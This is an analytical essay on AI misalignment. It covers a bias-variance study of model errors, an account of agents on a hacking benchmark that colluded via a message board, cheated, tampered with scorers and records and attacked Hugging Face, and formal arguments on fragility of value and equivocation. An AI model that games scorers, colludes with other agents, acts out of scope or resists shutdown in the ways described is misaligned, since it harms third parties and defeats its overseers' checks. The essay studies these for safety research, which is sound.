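The study applied several versions of this measure to models from 2025: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family. The tasks included multiple-choice science questions, real software bugs to fix, and questions about AI risk, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. Each model usually attempted each question at least 30 times.

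The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more random their errors became. When the researchers compared different attempts at the same question, those with longer reasoning were still much more incoherent, although about equally accurate. The pattern therefore isn't due only to harder questions taking longer. When asked about disconnection, Sonnet 4 gave a different response almost every time.

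As Qwen3 models grew to 32 billion parameters, their errors on easy questions became more systematic. On the hardest questions, incoherence, the random share of error, stayed level or rose with model size, though that trend was noisy. Incoherence can rise even when a model's total error falls. For example, if squared error falls from 100 to 20 and its bias component falls from 60 to 5, variance falls from 40 to 15, but incoherence rises from 40 to 75 percent.

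Hägele and colleagues also trained networks of various sizes to imitate an optimizer that moved step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger networks reduced their bias faster than their variance, which suggests that they learned the goal before they learned to pursue it consistently. The researchers conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than determined pursuit of a wrong goal.

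That counts against the idea that capable systems will generally behave like single-minded optimizers, but bias and variance correspond only roughly to having and lacking goals. A model that always gives the same wrong answer about a chemical reaction has a bias, probably because it has learned something false rather than because it has a goal. And an agent with a firm goal can look erratic. For example, an agent whose goal is to get its code through inspection might edit the tests in one run, copy a solution in another, and write a program that detects when it is being inspected in a third. Someone who compared the code would see three unrelated failures unless they considered what each was meant to achieve.

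The study also did not test the case where the substantive reading is most plausible, in which training objectives differ from what people want. The researchers believe the objectives for their tasks matched what people wanted reasonably well. Where objectives do not match, they expect the resulting bias to dominate as models improve, because other sources of error will shrink. They therefore see their results as a reason to work harder on faulty rewards. They also questioned the same finished model repeatedly, whereas claim 3 concerns what happens when developers train many systems in the same way.

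Averaging several answers is a simple way to reduce random error on ordinary questions. When Hägele and colleagues averaged o4-mini's answers in groups of up to 32, variance fell in proportion to group size and bias stayed the same. An agent that sends emails or deletes files can't average its actions like this, because it often can't undo the first attempt.

### The Hugging Face incident

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were much more capable than the ones that ran past coins. OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent has to break into software through a specified weakness and bring back some data, the "flag", as proof. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible, and agents given one often began looking for a way to cheat. In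 doing so, they discovered other agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate them from. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. METR found that agents joined in even though they recognised that the attack was out of scope.

The agents were also mistaken about how their work would be checked. Within hours they had worked out how to produce flags without solving the tasks, but they believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and disqualify them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that scorer worked. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never put such a check in place. If the agents had known this, they would have had much less reason to attack anybody, because they could have handed in flags they had not earned. Better information might have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, but it would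 not have made the agents do the task as OpenAI intended.

Imitation probably explains part of the scale of the cheating. The agent quoted earlier gave its peers' behaviour as a reason to continue, and a single agent handed out much of the work. Of 30 agents METR picked at random, 9 had received assignments that originated with that agent. An agent that does what other agents ask may be applying a habit of cooperation that is useful elsewhere. But the agent that set up the message board had nobody on it to copy, and others were trying to cheat before they found the board.

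An acquired goal, roughly to get a passing score by any means, fits more of the evidence. Agents tried to replace the software they were meant to break into, interfere with the scorer and alter the records of their own work. These very different actions would all have led to a passing score. In a summary of METR's report, Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, says that the most common reason agents gave for joining the attack was to learn how to trick or tamper with the scorer. They rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

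Even so, the agents' goal is hard to state exactly. Some agents deliberately ended their own runs, risking failure, to gather information for the others. That would be strange for an agent that cared only about its own score, unless it believed it had already disqualified itself, as some of them did. They may have wanted the whole group to pass, or they may have had no settled aim beyond completing whatever assignment came next.

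The substantive reading also requires the goal to come from how the designer built the system. Greenblatt notes that, according to OpenAI, agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May. If training rewarded them for scores they obtained by cheating, it could have taught them to pursue scores. But Greenblatt and his colleagues did not investigate this period. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future investigations to establish whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour.

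It is also hard to estimate from this incident how often agents would behave this way. The 1,200 agents on the message board were a small minority of the tens of thousands OpenAI launched, but at the height of the attack, the vast majority of those then active on the board took part. Most agents never faced both an impossible task and hundreds of other agents who were already cheating, and nobody knows how many would have resisted. The 700 attackers were also not independent cases, because most of them ran on one internal model that OpenAI describes as highly persistent. GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, accounted for roughly 5 percent of the activity. The behavior of many copies of one model provides little evidence about what a different training run would have produced.

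Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 very long transcripts and had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information, although METR says nothing important to its conclusions is missing except where its report notes otherwise. The reasons agents gave in the transcripts are useful evidence, but they are not always what caused the agents' actions.

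The incident was extreme, but the underlying behaviour also occurs elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues had already reported in February 2026 that models were exploiting loopholes in evaluations more often than before.

### How far up the scale

The game experiments establish claims 2 and 3 for small agents under conditions that researchers chose. The Hugging Face incident is good evidence for claim 2 in a far more capable system, and the break-in was plainly a harm that OpenAI minded, as claim 4 requires. The incident is weaker evidence for claim 3, because most of the activity came from one model. None of this shows that optimizers *reliably* acquire harmful goals. A little variety in training prevented most of the failures in CoinRun, and in four-fifths of their experiments, Karwowski and colleagues did not find the decline they were looking for.

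Claim 5, about catastrophe, has less support from trained systems. Thorstad argues that no known case of goal misgeneralization comes close to the degree of misalignment that arguments for catastrophe require, and that many cases depend on very simple systems. He expects such failures to become rarer as systems grow more capable and train in more varied environments. He points out that any current language model can explain why hoarding keys and ignoring the chests would be a mistake.

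The incident weakens the last part of Thorstad's argument, because the agents could explain that the attack was out of scope and still went ahead with it. But the rest of his objection stands, because breaking into a company to pass a test is far less extreme than accepting the permanent disempowerment of humanity to achieve a goal. According to The Decoder, METR thinks investigators should also ask whether agents would have done something more severe in other circumstances.

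Better evidence about rates would have to come from tests that developers did not use in training. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, describe a program that passes every test its developers supplied but contains a bug that none of the tests could catch. The AI system that wrote it may have exploited the tests or simply failed to generalize beyond them, and neither requires deliberate deception. They propose treating each thing a designer wants as a separate requirement with its own test and passing threshold. The developer trains the system on some requirements and checks it on others drawn at random. If it does much worse on the new ones, its success in training was misleading.

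They also calculate how much checking this takes. They measure failure on a requirement as the square of the amount the system misses its threshold by, on a scale from 0 to 1. Their simplest method needs 3,506 new requirements and about 70,000 test examples to estimate the difference in failure between old and new requirements to within 0.1, with 95 percent confidence. A large developer could manage that, and they describe a more efficient method for greater precision. It is harder to draw the requirements at random from everything the designer wants, since no designer can list all of it beforehand.

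## Whether a small difference in goals is enough for disaster

Researchers have not found a trained system whose goals would clearly lead to catastrophe. They may not need to if the fragility premise is true, that is, if even a small difference in goals is disastrous in a powerful enough system. Anyone who accepts the premise can go straight from claim 2, that a system's goals differ in some respect from the intended ones, to claim 5, that the difference is large enough for catastrophe. Claim 2, which is very modest and hard to refute, would then be enough to justify alarm, without evidence that the differences are systematic or already do harm.

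The premise also implies that even Thorstad's imaginary system, which slightly overvalues green tea and seemed hardly worth retraining, would threaten humanity once it became powerful enough.

### One missing value

Eliezer Yudkowsky made the best-known case for the premise in 2009. He argued that human value has many parts, and that losing just one could make a future worthless. "A single blow and all value shatters," he wrote, in a passage that Carlsmith quotes in *An even deeper atheism* (2024). Yudkowsky added that not every blow would do this, but that more than one kind could.

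A powerful system that understood everything people value except avoiding boredom might work out the best experience a person can have and replay it forever. If it instead left out contact with reality, it might keep everyone in machines that gave them pleasant illusions. If it left out consciousness, it might fill the universe with busy, successful beings that felt nothing.

Yudkowsky sometimes made a broader claim. He imagined an exact 1,000-byte description of worthwhile happiness, and said that the value an AI created would fall rapidly as someone altered the description. This claim covers errors in any direction, whereas each of his three examples removes something completely.

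Carlsmith reconstructs a more general argument from a version of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. For example, more expensive restaurant meals usually taste better. But someone who searched every physically possible meal for the most expensive one might end up with a plate of diamonds, because the search would go far beyond the meals restaurants sell, where price and taste are correlated.

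A slightly wrong goal may agree with the right one in familiar situations but not across everything a superintelligence could bring about. If the agreement disappears completely, we can't infer anything about how good a state of the world is from its scoring highest on the wrong goal. We should then expect that state to be about as good as a random arrangement of matter, which would almost certainly contain no one.

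Carlsmith does not consider this a proof, because someone still has to explain when and why the agreement breaks down. In the restaurant example, it breaks down because the goal is price alone, with no weight on taste. A diner who cared about both but gave price slightly too much weight would not order diamonds.

### What the proxy leaves out

One answer comes from a mathematical model in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020), in which a person gives a robot an incomplete goal. The model describes the state of the world with L numbers called attributes, one for each thing the person cares about. The person's utility, U, rises whenever one attribute rises and the others stay the same. The attributes compete for resources, so a cost function, C, also rises with each of them, and only states with C ≤ 0 are possible. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

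The person cannot list all L attributes, so the robot's proxy depends on only J of them. The robot then changes the world gradually, always staying within the possible states. The proxy either reaches its highest possible value or keeps rising without limit. The results do not depend on the robot's route.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first proved that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its minimum. The proxy doesn't reward lowering these attributes, but doing so frees resources that the robot can spend on something the proxy does include. If a missing attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it a little more and get a higher score, so the state would not be final.

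Their main example is a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Diversity and well-being are hard to measure, so the designers' proxy includes only revenue and engagement.

Suppose diversity and well-being start at 7 each, and revenue and engagement at 1 each, for a total of 16. As the system shifts attention towards revenue and engagement, the total can rise to 20, when all four stand at 5. It then falls to about 14.1 when diversity and well-being reach zero. The designers have lost something by leaving the system running, but with these numbers the loss is hardly a disaster.

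For a disaster, a missing attribute has to be able to fall much further. The paper's main theorem gives two conditions under which this drives utility below any given level. The first is that the floor of a missing attribute is low enough. The second is that, for any level of utility, the states that reach it within the resource limits form a compact set, meaning one that is closed and bounded, when the floors are ignored. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a result that is either impossible or bad. This is plausible when each attribute matters less and less, relative to the resources it uses, the more of it there is.

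In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth (2026) objects that the floors may be high enough to prevent the damage. In his example, people care about happiness (x) and beauty (y), and the true value is x + y. Neither can fall below zero, and 2ˣ + 2ʸ can be at most 20. A system that maximizes happiness alone ends up with x at about 4.25 and y at zero. If both started at 3, the true value falls from 6 to about 4.25. If both started at 2, it rises slightly, from 4 to about 4.25, because beauty can lose only 2 while happiness gains about 2.25.

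He also points out that the compactness condition rules out any utility function with a lowest possible value. That seems too strict, since optimizing a proxy can do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

Neth proposes two conditions that he finds more plausible. Under Minimal Balance, the best possible states all keep at least one of the omitted features above its floor, so optimizing the proxy will not lead to the best possible state. Under Actual Balance, some omitted feature is above its floor today, and every possible state in which it is at its floor is worse than the present, so optimizing the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than if they had done nothing. For example, a university department that rewards only the number of papers its members publish may gain at first. But if the papers end up having no significance at all, the department will be worse off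 than if it had left things alone, however many papers it publishes.

These conclusions resemble weaker and stronger claims about misalignment. Missing the best possible state is only a shortfall. Ending up worse off than today is a harm the designer would mind, but neither outcome has to be a catastrophe. Neth also notes that his results concern the long run and don't show how soon the harm would begin.

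Whether a missing attribute counts as a small difference depends on how we measure the difference. A proxy that includes 999 of the 1,000 things people care about is almost complete by count, but it gives the last one no weight, so a system that follows it would give up any amount of that thing for the slightest gain in any of the others.

### Ten units and two goods

The following example is invented and does not come from any of these papers. A system divides ten units of resources between two goods, a and b, which might be food and medicine. The true value of a division is

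> ln a + ln b,

where ln is the natural logarithm. It rises more and more slowly as the amount of a good increases, and falls without limit as the amount approaches zero. People therefore need some of both, and the best division is five units of each, worth 3.219.

| What the system maximizes | a | b | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| ln a + ln b | 5 | 5 | 3.219 |
| 0.55 ln a + 0.45 ln b | 5.5 | 4.5 | 3.209 |
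| 0.9 ln a + 0.1 ln b | 9 | 1 | 2.197 |
| ln a | towards 10 | towards 0 | falls without limit |
| 0.51a + 0.49b | towards 10 | towards 0 | falls without limit |

If a system ignores medicine, the true value falls without limit, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem predicts. But a system that weights the two goods 55 to 45 loses only about 0.01, however powerful it is. Even one that weights food nine times as heavily as medicine leaves people with a unit of medicine.

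The linear proxy, 0.51a + 0.49b, includes both goods, and its weights are closer to equal than 55 to 45. Yet maximizing it is as disastrous as ignoring medicine. Five units of each good score 5, while ten units of food with no medicine score 5.1. The proxy values the tenth unit of food as much as the first, so replacing medicine with food always raises the score, and the small difference in weights only determines which good disappears.

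So the kind of difference matters as well as its size, and a simple bound helps to explain why. Suppose a proxy uses the same scale as the true value and is never off by more than 0.1 in any possible state. The state the system chooses may be up to 0.1 worse than its proxy score, and the best state may be up to 0.1 better than its proxy score. Since the chosen state scores at least as high as the best one, it is at most 0.2 worse, no matter how hard the system optimizes.

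Goals that are nearly right *everywhere* are therefore not fragile. A disaster requires a large error in some state that the system can bring about. The linear proxy has such an error where medicine runs out, because it rates that state at about 5 when the state's true value is lower than any number. Someone who compared only divisions close to five and five might never notice this error. People who call a difference in goals small often mean that it is small in the situations they have examined, but a powerful system may bring about others.

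### Mistaking the means for the end

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes one source of errors in a goal. In its example, an assistant learns what Alice wants from her choices. If she picks vegetables over ice cream, she may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. An assistant that can't tell which will sometimes treat a means as something she wants for its own sake.

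The mathematical example has three states. An agent spends most of its time in a common state with a reward of 0. When it tries to leave, it succeeds with a small probability, ε, and reaches a stepping stone, where each step has a reward of −1. It can stay there or continue to the goal, which has a reward of M, and then return to the common state. The person wants the highest average reward per step.

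Suppose M is 100 and ε is 0.01. An agent that always moves on earns an average of about 0.97 per step, while one that stays on the stepping stone earns –1 per step, the worst possible result. But the stepping stone has high *value*, meaning that an agent that reaches it can expect a lot of reward afterwards. If the common state has a value of 0, the stepping stone's value is about 97 and the goal's is about 99.

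If the proxy is a mixture of 95 percent true reward and 5 percent value, the agent earns about 3.9 per step by staying on the stepping stone and only about 1 by going on to the goal. It therefore stays forever, which is the worst thing it could do. With only 1 percent value, it would still go to the goal. In this example, the agent's choice changes at about 2 percent.

Marklund and colleagues proved that for any fixed degree of mixing, however slight, the agent that scores best on the proxy scores worst on the true reward when M is large enough and ε is small enough. Someone who knows the degree of mixing can therefore design an environment in which it is disastrous, although if the environment is fixed first, a small enough degree of mixing is harmless.

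They identify two features of their example that make this possible. The agent cannot visit the most rewarding state often, and it can easily stay in another state that is promising but unrewarding. They expect the same problem in more complicated environments with these features, but their theorem covers only the three-state example. They also doubt that real learned rewards would fit their exact definition of a mixture.

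Something similar happened in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent has to climb a ladder and get a key. An agent trained on rewards learned from human preferences climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder. It might keep asking a patient to go one minute without washing her hands and never build up to an hour, because a cured patient would leave and earn it nothing more. They expect a well-meaning company to notice and fix this, but the system might then get stuck at another intermediate step.

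The paper also explains where the error comes from. A common way of learning rewards assumes that people judge a sequence of events by the rewards it contains. If people also consider where events are heading, the method can learn value in place of reward. The paper proves that this happens exactly when the method has unlimited comparisons of single steps. Such an error would be systematic, so developers could look for it. The result is therefore evidence about a particular training method, which is closer to what the substantive reading requires than a general claim about small differences.

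### Disasters that exist on paper

A developer might hope to prevent disaster by testing a system's goals before releasing it. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) ask how strict such a test would have to be. They call a goal *catastrophic* if a system that pursues it with more and more power always drives human value to its lowest possible level.

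In Cross and colleagues' simplest model, there are finitely many states of the world, and the test guarantees that the system disagrees with people about at most a certain share of them. For example, suppose a railway junction has two trains and two switches. People rate three of the four possible switch settings 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and they rate the fourth, which makes the trains crash, 0. A system that agreed with people about the first three but gave the crash a perfect 1.0 would pass a test that allowed one disagreement in four, and would then crash the trains. The researchers proved that, if people consider no state perfect and don't rate all states equally, some catastrophic goal will pass any test that allows even one disagreement.

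Their second model has a continuous range of states. A system passes the test if its error exceeds a small tolerance in at most a small share of cases. However strict the test, some catastrophic goal passes it. They construct one by starting with human values and adding a very narrow spike at the worst possible state, so that the system ranks this state as the best. The spike can be so narrow that the test will almost certainly miss it.

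The third model uses attributes, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell did, but the system's goal now includes all of them and differs from people's goals only in how it trades them off. For example, a restaurant trains an agent to pursue both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. The agent may still serve as many meals as possible and satisfy nobody.

Cross and colleagues give an exact condition for this kind of failure when the attributes are bounded. They consider every state in which no attribute can rise unless another falls. If people would hate one of these states, some goal that values all the right attributes leads to it. But such a goal can lead to the worst possible state only if the set of possible states has a rather unnatural shape.

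These results are only existence proofs, like the theorem by Skalse and colleagues about hackable rewards. Cross and colleagues say they have not shown that catastrophic goals are likely. They describe the goal with the narrow spike as not particularly natural, and they expect most natural goals that pass a strict test to be well aligned. The spiked goal would be a strange one to learn, because the system would agree with people about practically everything but place enormous value on one exact arrangement of wrecked trains.

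Calculating how likely catastrophic goals are requires specifying which goals training tends to produce. Cross and colleagues suggest assuming that simpler goals are more likely, but note that a goal's simplicity depends on the language used to describe it. Their theorems are therefore a good reason not to treat a passed test as a guarantee, but a much weaker reason to expect that a system which passes will be catastrophic.

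### Faces without nostrils

The AI researcher Katja Grace questioned the fragility premise in a 2019 essay. She doubted that even the slightest gap between a description of what is good and what is truly good would mean losing everything. She noticed that the usual examples involve someone writing down human values and leaving something out entirely. Carlsmith also mentions her point that removing boredom or consciousness is a very specific way for values to differ slightly.

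Grace compared this to describing a human face. A person who wrote down what a face looks like might forget to mention nostrils, and anyone who followed the description would produce something horrible. But AI systems that learn from photographs draw faces that usually look fine, and they rarely make that kind of mistake, though they do make others. Grace suspected that a system which learned human values from examples would be much closer to the truth than a written list. She also thought the usual argument assumed that one AI system would quickly take over the world and keep its first set of values forever.

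Her comparison fits the example with food and medicine. A person who writes down a goal may forget medicine, but a system that learns from how people divide their resources would be very unlikely to miss it. It would be more likely to get the weights slightly wrong, which would do almost no harm.

However, a system that draws typical faces is imitating photographs, not searching for the most face-like image possible. When researchers searched for the images that a recognition program rated highest, they often found patterns that no person would recognise. The program was reliable on photographs but made large errors on other images, and the search found those errors. A system that had learned human values equally well might be safe as long as it behaved as people typically do, but do terrible things if it searched for whatever scored highest.

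A system that learned from examples could also make the linear proxy's mistake. If people in its training data always kept between four and six units of medicine, a straight line would fit the data almost as well as a logarithm. Grace's argument is a good reason to expect fewer values to be missing, but it is less reassuring about situations nobody has been in.

### Disastrous to one another

The arguments for fragility apply to any two sets of values that differ slightly, and people's values differ too. Carlsmith points out that some of his friends would be happy with a future in which people repeat the best possible experience forever, or live in machines that give them pleasant illusions. Yudkowsky used both as examples of futures that have lost their value. If Yudkowsky is right, and the friends would still hold these views after careful thought, then putting one of them in charge of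 the universe would be a disaster from his point of view. AI researchers often illustrate worthless goals with an AI that turns everything into paperclips, and Carlsmith asks whether most people are "paperclippers" relative to each other.

Even people who agree about almost everything may want very different futures. A philosopher who wants as much happiness as possible and one who wants as little suffering as possible may give to the same charities and vote for the same party. But with unlimited power, the first would fill the universe with happiness, while the second might prefer it empty. The blogger Scott Alexander, whom Carlsmith quotes, compares moral systems to train lines that share a track through the city before ending in different towns.

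Taken far enough, this reasoning implies that people should fear even their own future selves, since reading a moving book can slightly change someone's values. Carlsmith does not accept this conclusion, and he says Yudkowsky doesn't either. Carlsmith expects that many people, even with enormous power, would create a far better future than one full of paperclips. But anyone who uses the fragility premise against AI has to explain why it doesn't apply equally to people, and then consider whether the same explanation could apply to AI.

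Carlsmith describes the idea that people would all agree about values if they thought for long enough as a strong and convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. People have similar bodies, genes and upbringings, but this may not be enough to make them agree exactly. Whether AI systems would also come to agree depends on why people would. If good arguments lead every careful thinker to the same values, they might lead a careful AI system there too. Yudkowsky doubts this, because an agent with a false belief eventually makes a wrong prediction, whereas nothing in the world corrects an agent that wants something unusual. If people would agree because of their shared biology, that gives little reason to expect AI systems to agree with them. Language models do have something in common with people, because developers train them on vast amounts of human writing, but nobody knows whether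 this is enough.

People's goals may also *saturate*, meaning that at some point people have enough. A woman who wants a comfortable house, good food and security for her children doesn't need a galaxy to get them. Once she has them, she may not mind what others do with the rest. In the example with ten units, if a system cares only about food but is satisfied with six units and leaves the other four for medicine, the true value is 3.178. This is very close to the best possible, even though the system's goal still omits medicine entirely.

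Carlsmith asks whether developers could make AI goals saturate too. Nothing rules it out in principle, and Thorstad's tea-loving system became harmless once the total score for tea had a limit. But a limit only prevents harm if the system stops when it has enough. If it worries that someone might take its six units of food, it may seize the other four to protect the six, and a very powerful system could do this easily. People also try to protect what they have, but most lack the power to take over a country to do it.

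Developers could also limit how hard a system searches. Cross and colleagues recommend studying *quantilizers*, which choose at random from some top fraction of the available actions instead of always taking the best. Suppose a quantilizer ranks every way of dividing the ten units by food alone and picks at random from the best tenth. It ends up with between nine and ten units of food, and the true value averages about 1.25. That is worse than choosing completely at random, which averages about 2.6, but far better than the unlimited loss from putting all ten units into food.

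Correction may be more promising for AI than for people, because developers can stop an AI system and retrain it. Nobody can rewrite another person's goals, although people do change their minds, lose elections and die. If a system cared only about food and developers stopped it at six units, they would get the same 3.178 as with a system that was satisfied with six.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell used their model to study whether people can correct a robot's goal as it acts. If the robot can waste resources, only switching it off immediately is safe in the worst case, since it might destroy a huge amount of something people care about for a tiny gain. If it wastes nothing and its proxy lists the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources they require, its first small steps are certain to improve things, and people can give it a new proxy before it goes too far. This works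 only if the robot changes the world slowly enough for people to react and does not stop them from changing its goal. If it can also hold every attribute outside the proxy constant, a suitable series of proxies leads to the best possible state.

Neth objects that this requires people to measure everything they care about, when they use proxies because they can't. He suggests a less demanding policy of stopping the system whenever things seem to be getting worse. People would need to know only whether things were improving, not by how much. This policy doesn't guarantee any improvement, but it avoids a long decline.

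Whether a small difference in goals leads to disaster depends on whether the system lets people stop it. The designers' goal for the system may include being easy to switch off, and a small error in that part would matter more than a small error elsewhere. Marklund and colleagues describe how an agent that people want to shut down could learn to value steps towards shutting down for their own sake. It may then stay on so that it can keep taking them.

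A further reason people are not disastrous to one another is that no one has unlimited power. Carlsmith suggests that, seen this way, the problem seems to be less about values than about the balance of power. People have never had identical values, and they get along partly because courts, elections, rivals and the need to trade prevent anyone from remaking the world alone.

A reader of Carlsmith's essay objected that if adding beings with different values always made things worse for everyone else, ordinary population growth would be harmful. They thought a world of 8 billion people was probably no worse for any one person than a world of 800 million, although each person has a smaller share of the power. The objection is fair against the idea that different values are dangerous in themselves. But population growth doesn't give any newcomer enough power to ignore everyone else, so the example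 doesn't count against the fragility premise.

Two systems with very bad goals can still produce a good outcome if their goals balance each other. Suppose one system cares only about food and another cares only about medicine, and each controls five units. Either would be disastrous alone, but together they provide five units of each, which is the best division possible. If the second system wanted gold instead, there would be no medicine, and people would be no better off than with one system.

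For this reason, Carlsmith does not think having many AI systems would be enough. People, or systems that care about them, must hold some of the power. Yudkowsky expects AI systems to become so much stronger than humans that people will have nothing to offer in trade and no way to defend themselves. The systems might then make peace with each other and divide up the world, but they would set none of it aside for people, just as one system that wants food and another that wants gold would set none aside for medicine.

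## Which reading arguments for AI risk need, and whether they switch between the two

The claim that every intelligent system is misaligned says nothing about danger by itself. It becomes an argument about AI risk when someone adds a premise about power:

> All intelligent systems are misaligned.
> Advanced AI will be an intelligent system.
> A misaligned system that becomes powerful enough leads to catastrophe.
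> So advanced AI leads to catastrophe if it becomes powerful enough.

The argument's premises are that all intelligent systems are misaligned and that misalignment combined with enough power leads to catastrophe. The conclusion follows if "misaligned" means the same thing in both premises, but it is hard to find a meaning that makes both well supported.

### Four ways to read the argument

If "misaligned" means "falls short of its designer's aims in some situation", the universal premise is almost certainly true of any system with open-ended tasks. But the catastrophe premise then covers every flaw, including a misquoted date, and nobody has evidence for a premise that broad. Central banks have great power over their economies and often miss their inflation targets, usually without ruining the country. A defender could reply that no central bank is powerful enough to test the premise, which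 may be true but isn't evidence for it.

If "misaligned" means "has acquired a goal that diverges from its designer's aims in a systematic and harmful way", the catastrophe premise becomes more plausible, although some harmful goals, like that of the grid system that neglects one town in a storm, would not threaten humanity. The universal premise becomes much less plausible, because most dogs are counterexamples, as are the CoinRun agents that learned to go for the coin once its position varied in training.

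A defender could drop the word "all" without weakening the argument much. Suppose 100 companies each train a powerful system, and each system independently has a 3 percent chance of acquiring a dangerous goal. The chance that at least one does is about 95 percent. If the companies all copied the same method and data, their systems might instead be all safe or all dangerous, with only a 3 percent chance that all 100 are dangerous. If the systems are independent, there would probably be many safe ones that could help people stop a dangerous one.

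An argument for AI risk can therefore hold even if optimizers acquire bad goals less reliably than the substantive reading claims. However, it requires those goals to diverge more severely from the designer's, because a goal that merely costs the designer money is not enough for catastrophe.

A writer can also equivocate by changing what "misaligned" means partway through the argument. They might support the universal premise with wasteful managers and chatbots that make things up, then support the catastrophe premise with a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips. Each premise looks reasonable next to its own examples, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because the managers and chatbots are misaligned in a different sense from the superintelligence.

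Finally, a writer can combine the weak universal premise, that every intelligent system's goals differ at least slightly from its designer's, with the fragility premise, that even a slight difference is catastrophic in a powerful enough system. This argument is valid, and its universal premise is very hard to refute, so whether it is sound depends mainly on the fragility premise. That premise holds for goals that are badly wrong in some state the system can bring about, but fails for goals that are nearly right everywhere.

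### Replacing the word

A reader can check whether an argument switches between the two readings by replacing every "misaligned" with the same definition and seeing whether the evidence still supports each premise. If it doesn't, the argument may still work with another definition, so one failure doesn't prove equivocation.

Suppose a safety team sends its managers this memo:

> Testers found 40 cases in which the assistant ignored part of an instruction, so it is misaligned. Misaligned AI tries to stop people from switching it off. We should therefore expect the assistant to resist being switched off.

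If "misaligned" means "sometimes fails to follow instructions", the 40 cases prove that the assistant is misaligned. But the memo then claims that any AI that ignores part of an instruction will resist being switched off, which the testers have no reason to believe. If "misaligned" means "has a goal that conflicts with the company's", resistance is more plausible. But then the 40 cases do not show that the assistant is misaligned, because an assistant that loses track of long instructions would produce the same results. Neither definition supports both steps, so the memo uses the first when it cites the 40 cases and the second when it predicts resistance.

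An argument that passes the test may still have false premises. If it fails, it can sometimes be repaired, because the writer may be relying on an unstated premise that connects the two meanings. The safety team could repair its memo, for example, if it had separate evidence that this assistant ignores instructions whenever they conflict with some goal of its own.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith suggested that people could, if necessary, stop talking about alignment and talk instead about unintended behaviour, or simply about catastrophic behaviour, whatever its source.

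The LessWrong answer that called misalignment "universal" does better than the memo because its writer states the fragility premise openly. A defender can drop the examples of laws and credit scores, which have no goals, and keep the example of politicians. That example is probably enough to support the modest claim that agents seldom share exactly the goals of the people who appoint them.

The repaired argument does not switch between the two readings, but its writer gives little evidence for the fragility premise. The writer asks readers whether they would want to be a random person in a world where someone like them had nearly infinite power. The writer's own answer is no. Most people would probably agree, but they might fear the powerful person's temper or mistakes rather than a slight difference in goals. Someone with exactly the right goals and unlimited power could still flood a valley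 by misunderstanding how a dam works.

### Alien drives and motives that are not exactly right

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares claim that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything remotely like current techniques, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die" (quoted in *IABIED Book Review*). This central thesis does not use the word "misaligned," but the argument for it could still switch between a weak claim and a strong one using different words.

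In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), Carlsmith reconstructs the argument in three premises:

1. AI systems built with current techniques will have a complex tangle of strange, alien drives that happened to lead to rewarded behaviour in training.
2. What such a system wants most is a world that people would consider basically worthless.
3. A superintelligent system of this kind could take over the world and get what it wants most.

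He thinks a more general argument lies behind this one, although Yudkowsky and Soares state it less explicitly. It replaces "strange, alien drives" with "motivations that aren't exactly right". This makes the claim about training much easier to defend, since hardly anyone expects developers to get an AI system's motives exactly right, but it makes the claim about what the system wants most much harder to defend, because that claim must apply to a system that differs only slightly from people.

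Yudkowsky and Soares appear to accept both readings. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the book's online supplement, they apply Yudkowsky's point about one missing value to a superintelligence that lacks only a preference for novelty. They also warn that an AI that acts nicely 95 percent of the time is not necessarily 95 percent nice. This seems right, since a con artist may be honest in 95 percent of his conversations and dishonest in the ones that involve money. But one bad action in 20 doesn't show that a system has alien drives, because it may have misunderstood the question.

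Someone can hold both readings without equivocating, as long as they support each with its own evidence. They would be switching between the two if they used ordinary chatbot faults to show that AI motives are not exactly right, and then treated those motives as alien.

In a related complaint, Carlsmith says that people worried about alignment often treat a chatbot's strange behaviour in a new situation as evidence that alignment is hard, but do not treat good behaviour in new situations as evidence that it is easy. He thinks anyone who counts the strange behaviour as evidence should count the good behaviour too.

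He is unsure whether AI systems will have alien drives, partly because they learn human concepts early in training. When current systems deceive people or resist shutdown, they mostly seem to pursue goals people can recognise, such as finishing a task or being helpful. Still, he finds it plausible that their motives would look quite strange if researchers understood them properly, and that the motives of more powerful systems would remain strange.

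He therefore asks what would follow if the motives *were* strange. He accepts the fragility premise for systems that care directly about long-term outcomes and optimize for them extremely hard. He grants that such a system would create a roughly worthless world if its values were not exactly right and it put no real weight on any values that were. But he denies that developers need to build such a system. They need systems that follow instructions safely, which above all means refusing to seize power or to resist shutdown, and he thinks this leaves much more room for error.

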